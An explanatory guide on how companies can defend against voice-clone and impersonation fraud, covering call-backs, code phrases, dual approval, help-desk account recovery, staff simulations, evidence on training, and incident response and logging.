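An employee who can't tell whether a caller's voice is real can still check the request. If the caller claims to be the finance director and asks for a payment, the employee can hang up, ring the director on the number in the company directory and ask whether he made the request. This check also works for emailed requests and against callers who impersonate someone without a voice clone.

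Gibson reports that Gartner wants companies to stop teaching employees to "spot the fake" and to make verification normal for any consequential request, on any channel. One argument for this is that many companies never learn whether a voice was fake. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for people who manage companies' money, surveys its field annually about payment fraud. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026) reports that 6% of respondents had a confirmed deepfake incident and 40% were unsure whether they had had one. A rule that required verification only when employees suspected a deepfake would have been little use to the 40%.

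### Which requests to verify

If a company demanded verification for every request, its staff would soon start skipping it. Verification is needed only for requests that would do serious harm if an employee granted them to an impostor. Poireault reports that Gartner singles out payment authorisation, account recovery and privileged access (access with administrator rights).

Changes to bank details and the release of sensitive data also belong on the list. A changed account number does no damage on the day of the call, but the next routine payment goes to the criminal. Unlike a stolen payment, which a bank can sometimes recall, a copied customer list cannot be recovered.

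Employees shouldn't have to judge whether a request is suspicious. A verification rule is easier to follow if its triggers are obvious, such as any payment to a new account or any login reset. A change to a supplier's phone number should also trigger verification. Otherwise a fraudster can register a new number, later ask for payments to go to a new bank account, and answer the confirmation call himself.

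A company can often refuse to act on phone requests for privileged access or data. Someone who wants administrator rights files a request in a system that requires their login, and a second administrator approves it. Someone who calls to ask for the payroll file gets a link that opens only with their own account. Neither method helps an employee who is locked out of their account, so account recovery needs separate rules.

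### Calling back

In a call-back, the employee ends the call and rings the supposed caller on a number the company already holds.

1. Write down the amount, the account and the reason for the payment. Tell the caller that company rules require a call-back.
2. End the call. Don't accept a transfer to a "colleague" or a "lawyer".
3. Find the number in a record that existed before the request, such as the staff directory or the signed contract with the supplier. Ignore any number that came from the caller, the email, the invoice or the phone's display.
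4. Ring that number and ask an open question, such as "Which payments are you expecting us to make today?" A busy executive may say yes to "Is that payment all right?" while thinking of a different one.
5. Ask the person for the amount and the last digits of the account number, and compare them with the notes.
6. Record who confirmed the request, when, and where the number came from. If nobody answers, the payment waits.

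Calling the executive back on a known number stops anyone who controls only the incoming call. It also defeats fake caller ID, which the FBI listed in July 2026 among the tricks that make scammers seem legitimate. A false name on the screen doesn't change where an outgoing call goes. The check usually takes a few minutes, but it can take several hours if the executive is on a plane.

The simplest mistake in verifying a request is to ring the wrong number. AFP (2026), the report on the survey, quotes a company that received new bank details by email from someone posing as a client. Its accounts staff confirmed the details by ringing the number in the email. The company avoided a loss only because its system didn't save the new details correctly and a later wire transfer to the fraudster's account bounced.

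A call-back to the correct number can still reach a criminal if he has carried out a SIM swap, in which he persuades a mobile operator to move the victim's number to a SIM card he holds. He can then answer in a cloned voice. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that they and their partners updated in July 2025, describes SIM swaps by a criminal group that targets large companies. A company should therefore also confirm its largest payments in a way that doesn't depend on a mobile number, for instance in person.

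Some crime insurance policies also require employees to confirm changed bank details with a separate call or email, and Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026) warns that skipping this step may jeopardise cover. A call is better because a criminal who has hijacked the supplier's mailbox can answer the email.

### Code phrases

Two people can agree on a secret phrase in advance, preferably face to face, and the employee who receives a sensitive request can then ask for it. Even a perfect voice clone fails this check within seconds if the caller doesn't know the phrase. In December 2025, the FBI recommended that families use a secret word. Some companies do something similar for payments. In AFP's survey, 42% used passcodes known only to the two parties to a wire transfer.

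People have to say the phrase aloud, so it can leak. A criminal could ring the finance chief first, pose as the employee, ask for the phrase and then use it on the real employee. He might also find it in a hijacked mailbox if someone has emailed it. Changing the phrase after every use limits the damage, but people then forget it more often, and an impostor would also claim to have forgotten it. The employee should call back whenever the caller has forgotten the phrase. He or she should also call back if the phrase is correct but the payment is large, because the phrase may have leaked without the employee knowing.

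### Second approvers and waiting periods

Dual approval requires one employee to enter a payment and another to release it, so a fraudster who deceives only the first employee gets nothing. It takes up a second person's time, and payments stall when the approver is away.

Dual approval fails when the approver trusts the first employee and checks only that the form is complete. AFP quotes a company that received plausible fake invoices from a supplier's hijacked mailbox and processed them "in the normal way with all approval steps". Someone had entered the fraudster's bank details before the treasury could confirm them. Payment software can prevent this by holding any change of bank details until someone has recorded a call-back.

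Many companies require a second signature only above a certain amount, and a fraudster who knows the limit can ask for less. It is safer to apply the limit to the total paid to a new account over, say, a month. The second approver should also sign off under their own login, because the employee may otherwise count the "finance chief" on the phone as the second signature.

A waiting period counters pressure to act quickly. AFP advises companies to set standard turnaround times for payments and to examine emergency payments closely. A company might hold the first payment to any new account for 24 hours and notify the executive who supposedly asked for it. CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion, lists pauses among the defences for consumers, who can use the time to reconsider, but an employee who believes he is helping with a secret acquisition may not reconsider. Arup's employee in Hong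 Kong took about a week to check with head office, so a one-day pause on its own might have changed nothing. Waiting is also a problem when a deal must close on a certain day.

Organisations can also ask new suppliers to confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. AFP's article describes a company that began requiring this after someone used a deepfake to request a wire transfer over the messaging app Slack. The recording is useful evidence in a later dispute, but it is weak proof of identity because the staff have never seen the supplier's face before.

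### A request for $480,000

Suppose a fraudster who sounds like the finance chief calls an accounts employee late on a Friday. He asks the employee to send $480,000 to a new account before the bank closes, supposedly to secure an acquisition. The employee believes him, but company rules require a call-back and a second approver.

Suppose that the call-back fails to stop 5% of such frauds and the second approver fails to stop 20%. These rates are invented. The chance that both fail is:

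P(both fail) = P(call-back fails) × P(approver fails, given that the call-back failed)

If the two failures are independent, the approver's failure rate is still 20% after a failed call-back, and the chance that both checks fail is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. Independence would be realistic if the employee had misheard an answer and the approver then made his own enquiries.

But the call-back may have failed because the fraudster had hijacked the finance chief's mobile number. An approver who rings the same number will also reach the fraudster, and one who sees the note "confirmed by phone" may not ring anyone. If the approver misses every fraud that gets past the call-back, both controls fail together 5% of the time, as often as the call-back alone.

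| Controls | Chance that the fraud succeeds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $480,000 |
| Second approver only | 20% | $96,000 |
| Call-back only | 5% | $24,000 |
| Both, and the same deception always defeats both | 5% | $24,000 |
| Both, and the same deception defeats both in half of the failed call-backs | 3% | $14,400 |
| Both, with independent failures | 1% | $4,800 |

In the fourth row, the second approver adds nothing to the call-back, however careful he is, because he relies on the same phone number. He needs a separate source, so he might call the company's usual lawyers on a number from an old contract and ask whether the acquisition exists. If nobody can confirm the request before the bank closes, the $480,000 stays where it is until Monday.

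### Why a strong login isn't enough

Phishing-resistant authentication lets employees log in without a code that they could read out to a caller posing as the IT department or type into a fake site. It usually relies on a hardware key or a passkey, a similar digital key stored on a phone or computer. When an employee logs in, the website sends a random number, and the key produces a signature that is valid only for that site's address, so a signature made on a fake site doesn't work on the real one. Older methods lack this protection. The FBI and CISA describe callers who talk employees into sharing one-time codes, and attackers who send login prompts repeatedly until someone presses "Accept".

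Login protections such as hardware keys do little good if a caller can get the help desk to reset the login, as the caller in the Clorox case allegedly did. If an agent removes an employee's supposedly lost key from the account and registers the caller's phone instead, the attacker can log in without the key.

According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider often works towards a reset over several calls. In the first calls, the group learns what the help desk requires for a reset. It then calls employees and help desks to collect that information about a particular employee, and asks for the reset once it has it. A recovery procedure therefore has to be safe even when the attacker knows every step of it. A banker quoted in AFP's article sensibly advises companies not to paste their fraud procedures into public chatbots, but anyone can still learn some of those procedures by phoning.

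### NIST's rules for recovery

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers recovery in the current edition of its guidelines for federal agencies, SP 800-63-4, which other organisations can use as a benchmark. For an account with two-factor login, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require one of the following:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods
- one recovery code and one login factor that still works
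- a repeat of the identity check from when the person enrolled, if there was one

The user can save a recovery code in advance, receive one at an address on file, or get one through a trusted contact chosen earlier. A code sent by text or voice call expires within 10 minutes, and one sent by email within 24 hours. The account holder also gets a notification of every recovery. NIST allows other methods, such as dealing with a support agent, but the organisation has to base them on a risk analysis and document them. It would struggle to justify a help desk resetting logins for anyone who knows a staff number.

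Under the second option, a password counts as a login factor, so a criminal with a stolen password and a hijacked phone number could receive the texted code and pass. Scattered Spider buys stolen credentials and carries out SIM swaps. The same rules apply to most accounts at NIST's highest login level, which requires a key that nobody can copy from the device. People who originally proved their identity in a supervised, on-site session must instead pass a biometric comparison. A company that has paid for hardware keys should therefore go beyond the minimum and stop accepting texted codes for recovery.

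An organisation can also reduce the number of account recoveries. NIST recommends encouraging users to keep at least two separate means of logging in. An employee who loses a key but still has a spare can use it to register a replacement without having to prove their identity to the help desk.

### Checking a caller at the help desk

Some employees will still ring with no working login and no recovery code. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, covers these calls in *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), written in response to attacks linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters. It advises the agent to call the employee back on a known number, then hold a live video call in which the employee shows a government identity document next to their face. The agent should also get approval from the employee's manager through a separate channel. If video isn't possible, the employee may have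 to come in person. An employee number, a social security number or a manager's name isn't enough, because the attackers already have such details from earlier breaches.

Mandiant recommends the video and identity checks as a temporary measure when the risk is high. Organisations have good reason to make the checks permanent for administrators' accounts.

The manager can help verify the employee's identity because she knows him and can ask him something that isn't in any database. But the agent has to get her contact details from company records, not from the caller, and she has to contact the employee before approving the request. A manager who gets five such requests a week may click "approve" without contacting the employee. Meeting in person is the best defence against any kind of deepfake, but a remote employee may lose a day's work travelling to an office.

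Showing an identity document on a video call doesn't reliably prove who the caller is. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a deepfake video that impersonates the person on a stolen driving licence. The attacker can feed the fake video directly into the call, without using a camera. NIST's countermeasures include tests for a live person, authenticated cameras and analysis of the incoming video for signs of forgery. An agent on an ordinary video call is unlikely to have these, and can't feel the card or tilt it to check the hologram. Comparing the caller with a photograph that the company already holds is a better check, though a good face swap could pass that too. A video check can therefore supplement the call-back and the manager's approval, but can't replace them.

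Gartner recommends strong authentication for participants in online meetings. This protects meetings between colleagues, but it can't verify someone who is calling because they have no login. Voice recognition doesn't solve this problem either, since Gartner warned in 2025 that deepfake voices threaten automated voice authentication.

Callers may also claim to work for a supplier. Mandiant advises ending the call without giving the caller anything, then contacting the supplier's account manager using the contact details on file.

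The agent also needs to know what to do when a caller fails the checks. NCSC New Zealand's *Attack on the helpdesk* describes callers who say the agent's boss will be angry, or who have a baby crying in the background. The agency recommends clear criteria for resets, including what happens when callers can't sufficiently verify themselves. Agents are under less pressure if they can offer an appointment at the nearest office instead of only refusing. Britain's NCSC similarly advises companies in *Incidents impacting retailers* to review how their help desks authenticate staff.

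### Monitoring after a reset

The Center for Internet Security's *Vishing* notes that a reset by a deceived help-desk employee looks like authorised behaviour to security software, so it is less likely to trigger an alert than an attacker's direct actions. Companies therefore have to watch an account after any help-desk reset.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) lists signs that someone has abused account recovery, including new login devices that suddenly appear on privileged accounts, resets that bypassed normal procedure, and identity changes made from unusual places or at unusual times. In September, Gartner also advised companies to use controls that detect abuse after a successful login or reset, and to compare reports of impersonation with recoveries, new devices, changes in privileges and financial transactions. A strange call and a new phone on the finance chief's account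 the next day may each look harmless to someone who sees only one of them.

Alerts may come too late. McWalters (2026) reports in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter* that the median time between a successful intrusion and its hand-off to another attacker fell from eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. Automatic limits don't depend on anyone reading an alert. For the first day after a reset, a company could block large downloads, payment approvals and changes to other accounts. This would irritate employees who really had lost their keys, but they could still read their email.

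### The evidence that these controls reduce losses

For identity and recovery, Gartner recommends combining phishing-resistant authentication, risk-based identity checks, trusted verification channels and the monitoring described above. Official guidance from the United States, Canada and New Zealand is largely consistent with this. These are expert recommendations, and none is supported by a measured reduction in losses from fake calls.

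For payments, the closest thing to a measurement is AFP's January 2026 survey of 465 treasury professionals, sponsored by the bank Truist. Respondents said which controls their organisations used against business email compromise and how well they thought each worked.

| Control | Organisations using it | Rated very effective | Rated effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back to a number from official records | 94% | 63% | 31% |
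| Senior sign-off above a threshold | 94% | 52% | 32% |
| Passcodes known only to both parties | 42% | 52% | 26% |
| Training to identify fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% | 42% |

Treasury staff rate call-backs highest, above training in spotting fakes. But these ratings are opinions about email fraud, and someone whose company has never lost money may credit a control that no fraudster has tested. Comparing losses with and without call-backs would be difficult, because only about 28 of the 465 organisations don't use them. Passcodes would be easier to study, because the sample divides more evenly between organisations that use them and those that don't.

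Insurance claims provide harder numbers, but the cause of the changes is unclear. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, reports in *Bank Impersonation* that claims for funds transfer fraud became 18% less frequent in 2025 and that the average loss fell 14% to $141,000. Better verification, faster responses by banks or a change in the attackers' targets could each have contributed. In early 2026, Coalition saw more scams in which someone posed as the victim's bank by phone or message.

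The case for call-backs is mostly based on how they work, which doesn't depend on how good voice clones become. A call-back takes so little effort that this is reason enough to use one before anyone has run a trial.

### Urgent work and offended executives

The usual objection, that these checks slow down urgent work and insult senior people, has some force. A company can lose a deal while it waits for a call-back, and an engineer locked out during an outage can't fix it. Junior employees know that a chief executive may be annoyed at having to prove who she is to them.

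The delay costs less than it might seem to if the company checks only high-risk requests. If it verifies 200 a month at 10 minutes each, the work takes about 33 hours, which at $60 an hour costs $2,000 a month or $24,000 a year. If the two checks in the $480,000 example fail independently, they cut the expected loss by $475,200, so they would pay for themselves if the company faced one such attempt about every 20 years. If only one employee in ten would have believed the caller, the company would need to face one about every two years. Neither figure includes the cost of a missed deal, which a company can reduce by naming deputies who can confirm a request when the executive is unreachable.

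McWalters argues that companies should stop judging help-desk staff by average call length when they handle sensitive requests, because this measure pushes them to rush identity checks. He works for Google Cloud, which sells security services, but this advice costs nothing to follow. He also recommends moving executives to hardware keys and device-bound passkeys first, which makes it harder for them to treat security as a chore for junior staff.

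Whether a caller takes offence at being checked depends mostly on who made the rule. A check sounds like an accusation when an employee decides to challenge one caller, but if the chief executive has told all staff in writing to call her back before acting on any payment request, the employee is following her instructions.

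## Testing staff, responding to calls and recording them

A call-back rule protects a company only if employees follow it while a convincing caller is on the line. Gartner recommends simulations to find out whether they do. According to Gibson, Gartner advises training employees, and the people who approve their requests, to pause, verify and report anything high-risk, and then testing whether they verify and report.

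Pausing stops the caller from controlling the pace. Reporting the call mostly helps other employees, because a caller who fails with one can ring the next. A company can test these habits more easily than the ability to recognise a fake voice, since phone records show whether the employee rang the finance director back.

### Designing a simulated call

Suppose a tester rings an accounts employee, poses as the finance director and asks for $18,000 to go to a new account today. The employee should end the call, ring the director on the number in the directory and report the attempt. The director has to know about the test, because the employee will call him back and he should say that he did not request the payment. Someone in finance also has to know, so they can stop the payment if the employee enters it.

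Before the tester uses a clone of the director's voice, the director should agree in writing to the script, the dates and the software that will hold his recordings. The company should delete the clone after the test, because a stolen copy could be used for fraud. It should preferably ask senior people for their voices, because they can refuse more easily than junior colleagues.

Many tests don't need a voice clone, because a help-desk agent won't know most employees' voices. To measure how much cloning adds, a company can use one script and randomly assign employees to hear either the clone or an ordinary tester.

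The test caller can say that the matter is urgent and confidential, as a real fraudster would. Threats of dismissal, invented medical emergencies and promises of a bonus go too far, and the caller should stop if the employee becomes distressed. Imitating executives can also cause problems for people other than the employee being tested. In the experiment behind *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company cancelled a simulated email from its chief executive after it confused staff.

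*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes two safeguards at a university that also suit phone tests. The security team didn't store anything people typed into its fake login pages, and it consulted a committee of trusted staff before each launch. A phone tester should similarly interrupt an employee who starts to read out a real password.

Some of the test calls should be harmless, so that the company can see whether training has made staff refuse everybody. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) mixed scam calls with benign ones, such as a courier asking for public information to deliver a package.

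Ucar (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, says that fraudulent help-desk calls cluster around shift handovers at about 9am and 5pm, when temporary staff may be covering the phones. He gives no figures, but organisations could easily schedule some of their tests at those times.

Staff should know that the company runs tests, but not when, and that nobody will punish them for failing. Jessica Barker of Cygenta told Page that employees need to feel able to report mistakes without fear of blame. An employee who has just paid a fraudster and expects to be sacked may delay reporting it, which gives the fraudster time to move the money.

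### What to measure

The main result is whether the employee completed the verification before acting. The company should also record how many minutes passed between the call and the report, because an employee who hangs up at once but doesn't report the call leaves colleagues exposed, even though the payment is safe.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends publishing a flow diagram, as medical trials do, to show how many people the testers assigned, reached, followed up and analysed. A phone test at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, a US regulator, shows why this matters. According to FEDweek, auditors rang 120 employees and contractors, claiming that their work passwords had appeared on the dark web. They spoke to only five people and left messages for the rest. Forty-five people didn't report the call, so 62.5% did. This is useful evidence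 about reporting, but it provides almost none about how staff handle a live conversation.

A perfect score can also mislead. Suppose 60 employees answer a simulated call and all of them verify the request. If each employee had a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

P(no failures in 60 tests) = (1 − p)⁶⁰

With p at 5%, this comes to 4.6%, so about one in 20 companies with that failure rate would still get a perfect score. Statisticians therefore put the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a company would need about 300 tests without a failure to bring it down to 1%. At a 5% failure rate, a company that received ten deepfake calls in a year would have a 40% chance of falling for at least one.

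The calculation assumes 60 independent tests. Ringing ten people six times each provides less evidence, as does ringing a department where the first person called warns the others. The limit also applies only to calls like the simulated one, and a criminal may be more persuasive than the tester.

Improvements in test results don't necessarily last. Truthdig's *IRS Workers Fall for Simulated Password Scam* reports that auditors posing as help-desk staff repeatedly tested employees of the US tax agency. In 2001, 71% of employees complied. The figure fell to 35% in 2004, after the agency tried to raise awareness, but in a later test 60% of 102 employees gave their usernames and agreed to change their passwords to ones the caller suggested.

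### Does training work?

The best evidence comes from email, and it is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial that sent monthly simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Employees who clicked on a bad link saw advice if they were in a training group and an error page if they were in the control group.

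The trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average, and their odds of failing were 9.5% lower. Results depended far more on which email was sent. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy fooled 30.8%.

The effect is small partly because few people read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who were given one but did not complete it. They may simply have been more careful, although completing the non-interactive version brought no such benefit.

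*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a better result. Among more than 1,300 employees who received simulated phishing emails and training during 2024, the failure rate fell from 8.5% to about 4.2%. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and nobody received the same template twice. If the emails varied as much as those at UC San Diego, slightly easier ones later in the year could explain the whole improvement.

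Failing a test can make people more likely to fail the next one. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 email simulations sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one simulation clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Much of this gap arose because some people are generally more likely to click. Clicking and then seeing the training page added an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points to the chance of clicking next time. Pages that urged employees to report suspicious messages largely removed this effect.

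Hydari and colleagues suspect that failing a test without consequences emboldens some people, which is an argument against the no-punishment rule. Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives this some support, in which employees who received only a warning about the consequences of future failures did as well as those who received training. Neither result shows that punishment would make staff report a fraudulent call more quickly, and it could easily make them slower. A private conversation and a repeat test would give failure a mild consequence without giving anyone a reason to hide it.

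Training may do more to increase reporting of phishing emails than to reduce clicking on them. DomainTools (2025) quotes Verizon's 2025 report, which found that recently trained users reported phishing emails at a rate of about 21%, against a base rate of 5%. Recently trained users may also differ in other ways, but a fourfold gap is large, and it supports Gartner's emphasis on reporting.

The largest recent experiment on voice phishing tested consumers. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a simulated call. Across five scams, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, gives 36.1% for the most effective version, in which a cloned voice played a sister in distress. The best predictor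 of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not listeners thought the voice was human.

These participants were judging a scenario, with no money at stake and no conversation to manage, and the percentages include people who were unsure, so a finance department can't assume the same rates would apply to its staff. The result about persuasiveness is more useful because it suggests that a company should vary the story in its simulated calls before it spends money on better voice clones.

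None of these experiments tested whether training makes employees call back before they pay. A company's own simulations, with a randomly chosen group trained later than the rest, would test this better than more email trials.

### Verizon's 40% figure

Verizon found that the median "click" rate in phishing simulations was 40% higher for voice, text messages and similar methods than for email. Several articles repeat the figure as evidence that voice attacks are 40% more successful than email, but it doesn't measure real attacks. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 2% and 1.4%. In a company with 1,000 employees, that is 20 people instead of 14.

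The comparison has several weaknesses:

- It rests on only 35 non-email campaigns. Ucar quotes Verizon's own description of this as a "small ish sample size".
- It doesn't isolate voice. According to PhishingBox's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, the phone group also includes emails that ask the recipient to ring a number.
- The campaigns used different lures on different employees. At UC San Diego, the most effective email fooled 17 times as many people as the least effective one, so a difference of 1.4 times could come entirely from the stories.
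- Nobody clicks on a phone call, and the published summaries don't explain what counted as a click in a voice simulation.

Ucar nonetheless concludes that the median employee is about 40% more likely to fall for a vishing attempt than for an email one, "all else equal". Other conditions were not equal, and his company supplied voice and text data to Verizon and sells these simulations. Page wrongly attributes the 40% to texts combined with voice calls. Verizon compared phone-based campaigns with email campaigns and didn't test combinations, so the figure is no evidence that adding a call to a text makes a fraud more effective.

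The finding is still a reasonable argument for testing staff by phone as well as by email, but it is too weak to predict how many would fail.

### The first hour after a suspected call

An employee who reports a suspicious call may already have paid the caller or reset a login. The company should deal with the payment or reset before checking whether the voice was synthetic, because the bank and the security team would take the same steps for a human impostor. The times below are suggested targets.

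1. Report by phone (first five minutes). The employee rings the security team and explains what the caller wanted and what he or she has already done. An email could sit unread, and the attacker may have access to the mailbox.
2. Stop the money (by 15 minutes). Finance cancels the payment if it is still waiting for approval. If it has gone, finance rings the bank's fraud desk on a number already on file, asks for a recall, and asks the bank to contact the receiving bank. It should have the amount, time, payment reference and destination account ready.
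3. Lock the account (at the same time, by someone else). The security team suspends any account the caller may have reached, ends its open sessions and removes login devices added since the call. Changing the password alone can leave an attacker logged in.
4. Keep the evidence (by 30 minutes). Someone saves the call log, the displayed number, the meeting link, related messages and any voicemail or recording. The employee writes down what the caller said before talking it over with colleagues. Phone and meeting systems may delete records automatically, so the company should ask its providers to keep them.
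5. Warn the likely next targets (also by 30 minutes). These include the person imitated, the help desk and other staff who can make payments. A useful warning describes the story and the request, for instance "someone posing as the finance director wants $62,000 for a deposit".
6. Report the crime (within the hour). The company tells the police and its insurer, and passes the police reference to the bank.

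A caller claiming to be from the bank's fraud team during this hour may be one of the criminals, so finance should hang up and call the bank on the number it already has on file.

A recall is a request that the receiving bank may refuse, and the money may already have moved to another account. The FBI advises US victims to contact their bank immediately and file a complaint with its Internet Crime Complaint Center, which has a team that works with banks to freeze stolen funds. In 2024 that team froze about $562 million, or 66%, of the $848 million at stake in the cases it took up.

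That is an encouraging rate, but it covers only cases that reached the team and seemed worth pursuing. It also doesn't show how the chance of recovery falls with each hour. For international wires, the FBI has used a limit of 72 hours from the transfer, which is better treated as the point when recovery becomes unlikely than as a deadline to work towards.

### Connecting the call to other events

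Gartner advises comparing impersonation reports with account recoveries, new devices, privilege changes and payments. The security team can search all four kinds of record for the names of the employee who took the call and the person the caller imitated, from perhaps a week before the call to several days after it.

It is important to match suspicious calls to login resets by employee name. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees handles 300 login resets a month, or about ten a day. A reset somewhere in the company on the day of a suspicious call is then to be expected and doesn't suggest a link. But the chance that one particular employee has a reset on a given day is about 1 in 1,000. If someone imitates the payroll manager at 10:00 and the payroll manager's login is reset at 10:20, this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

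The match is a good reason to ring the payroll manager and to block payments from her account until she answers. It doesn't prove fraud, because she may really have lost her phone and sounded strange to the agent, in which case a reset after the call would be normal.

When a new device appears on an administrator's account, the team should also check whether anyone rang the help desk about that administrator beforehand. This can uncover a call that the agent found convincing and never reported.

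Poireault reports that Gartner also wants incident response playbooks to cover "multimodal impersonation", in which an attacker imitates someone through several media. A company should keep the email, call and video meeting from the same attack in one case file, even if three employees report them separately. Gartner also wants the playbooks to cover AI agents that attackers have compromised or misused. If a company lets such an agent make payments or reset logins, someone on duty needs to be able to suspend it as quickly as they could suspend an employee's account.

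### A log that separates the fraud from the voice

Deepfake counts are confusing mostly because the single label "deepfake incident" can refer to a strange voice, a failed fraud or a large loss. A log with a separate field for each fact avoids this.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Channel | Phone, voicemail, voice-only meeting or video meeting, plus any earlier email or text |
| Person imitated | Name and role, and whether the employee knew the voice |
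| Request | Payment, login reset, data or something else, with the amount |
| Outcome | Refused, verified as false, granted or genuine caller, with any loss and the times of the call and report |
| Evidence that the voice was synthetic | Confirmed, probable, suspected or none |

The last field needs definitions that two people would apply in the same way:

- Confirmed: a specialist has examined a recording and found synthetic speech, or investigators have found the audio or software used for the call.
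- Probable: someone who knows the voice well took the caller for the real person, who denies making the call. A human mimic could occasionally manage this, but a clone is much more likely to.
- Suspected: the voice sounded odd or detection software raised an alert, and there is no stronger evidence.
- None: nothing points to a synthetic voice. The caller may still have used one.

The security team should update the entry when new evidence arrives, but keep the original rating and its date. The following three entries are invented examples of what one company might record in a year.

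| | 4 March | 17 June | 9 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Phone | Voice-only Teams meeting | Phone, to the help desk |
| Person imitated | Finance director, whom the employee had met once | Chief executive, whom the employee speaks to weekly | Network engineer, unknown to the agent |
| Request | Pay $62,000 to a new account | Send the payroll file | Reset a login |
| Outcome | Granted; reported after 50 minutes; bank recovered $40,000 | Call-back showed it was false; reported after six minutes; no loss | Granted; caller copied customer records; account locked after 25 minutes |
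| Evidence | Suspected: voice seemed flat, no recording | Probable: employee recognised the voice, executive denies calling | None |

Did this company have a deepfake incident? The answer depends on how much evidence the question requires and whether a failed attempt counts.

| Evidence required | Counting every attempt | Counting only attempts that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| None, so any impostor counts | Yes, three | Yes, two |
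| At least suspected | Yes, two | Yes, one |
| At least probable | Yes, one | No |
| Confirmed | No | No |

The company's CISO could truthfully answer Gartner's question either way. Verizon would exclude the June call regardless of the evidence about the voice, because it defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and the employee sent nothing. The October call may have done the most damage, but it would not be counted if the question required any evidence of a synthetic voice.

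A board would learn more from the entries than from a yes-or-no answer. It could see that impostors called three times and succeeded twice, that the company lost $22,000 and some customer records, and that one voice was probably a clone. It could also see that the help desk needs attention before the company buys voice detection.

Calls that turn out to be genuine should stay in the log, because they show how often staff raise false alarms. Simulated calls belong in a separate file. Otherwise, a company could report its own test as a real deepfake call in next year's survey.
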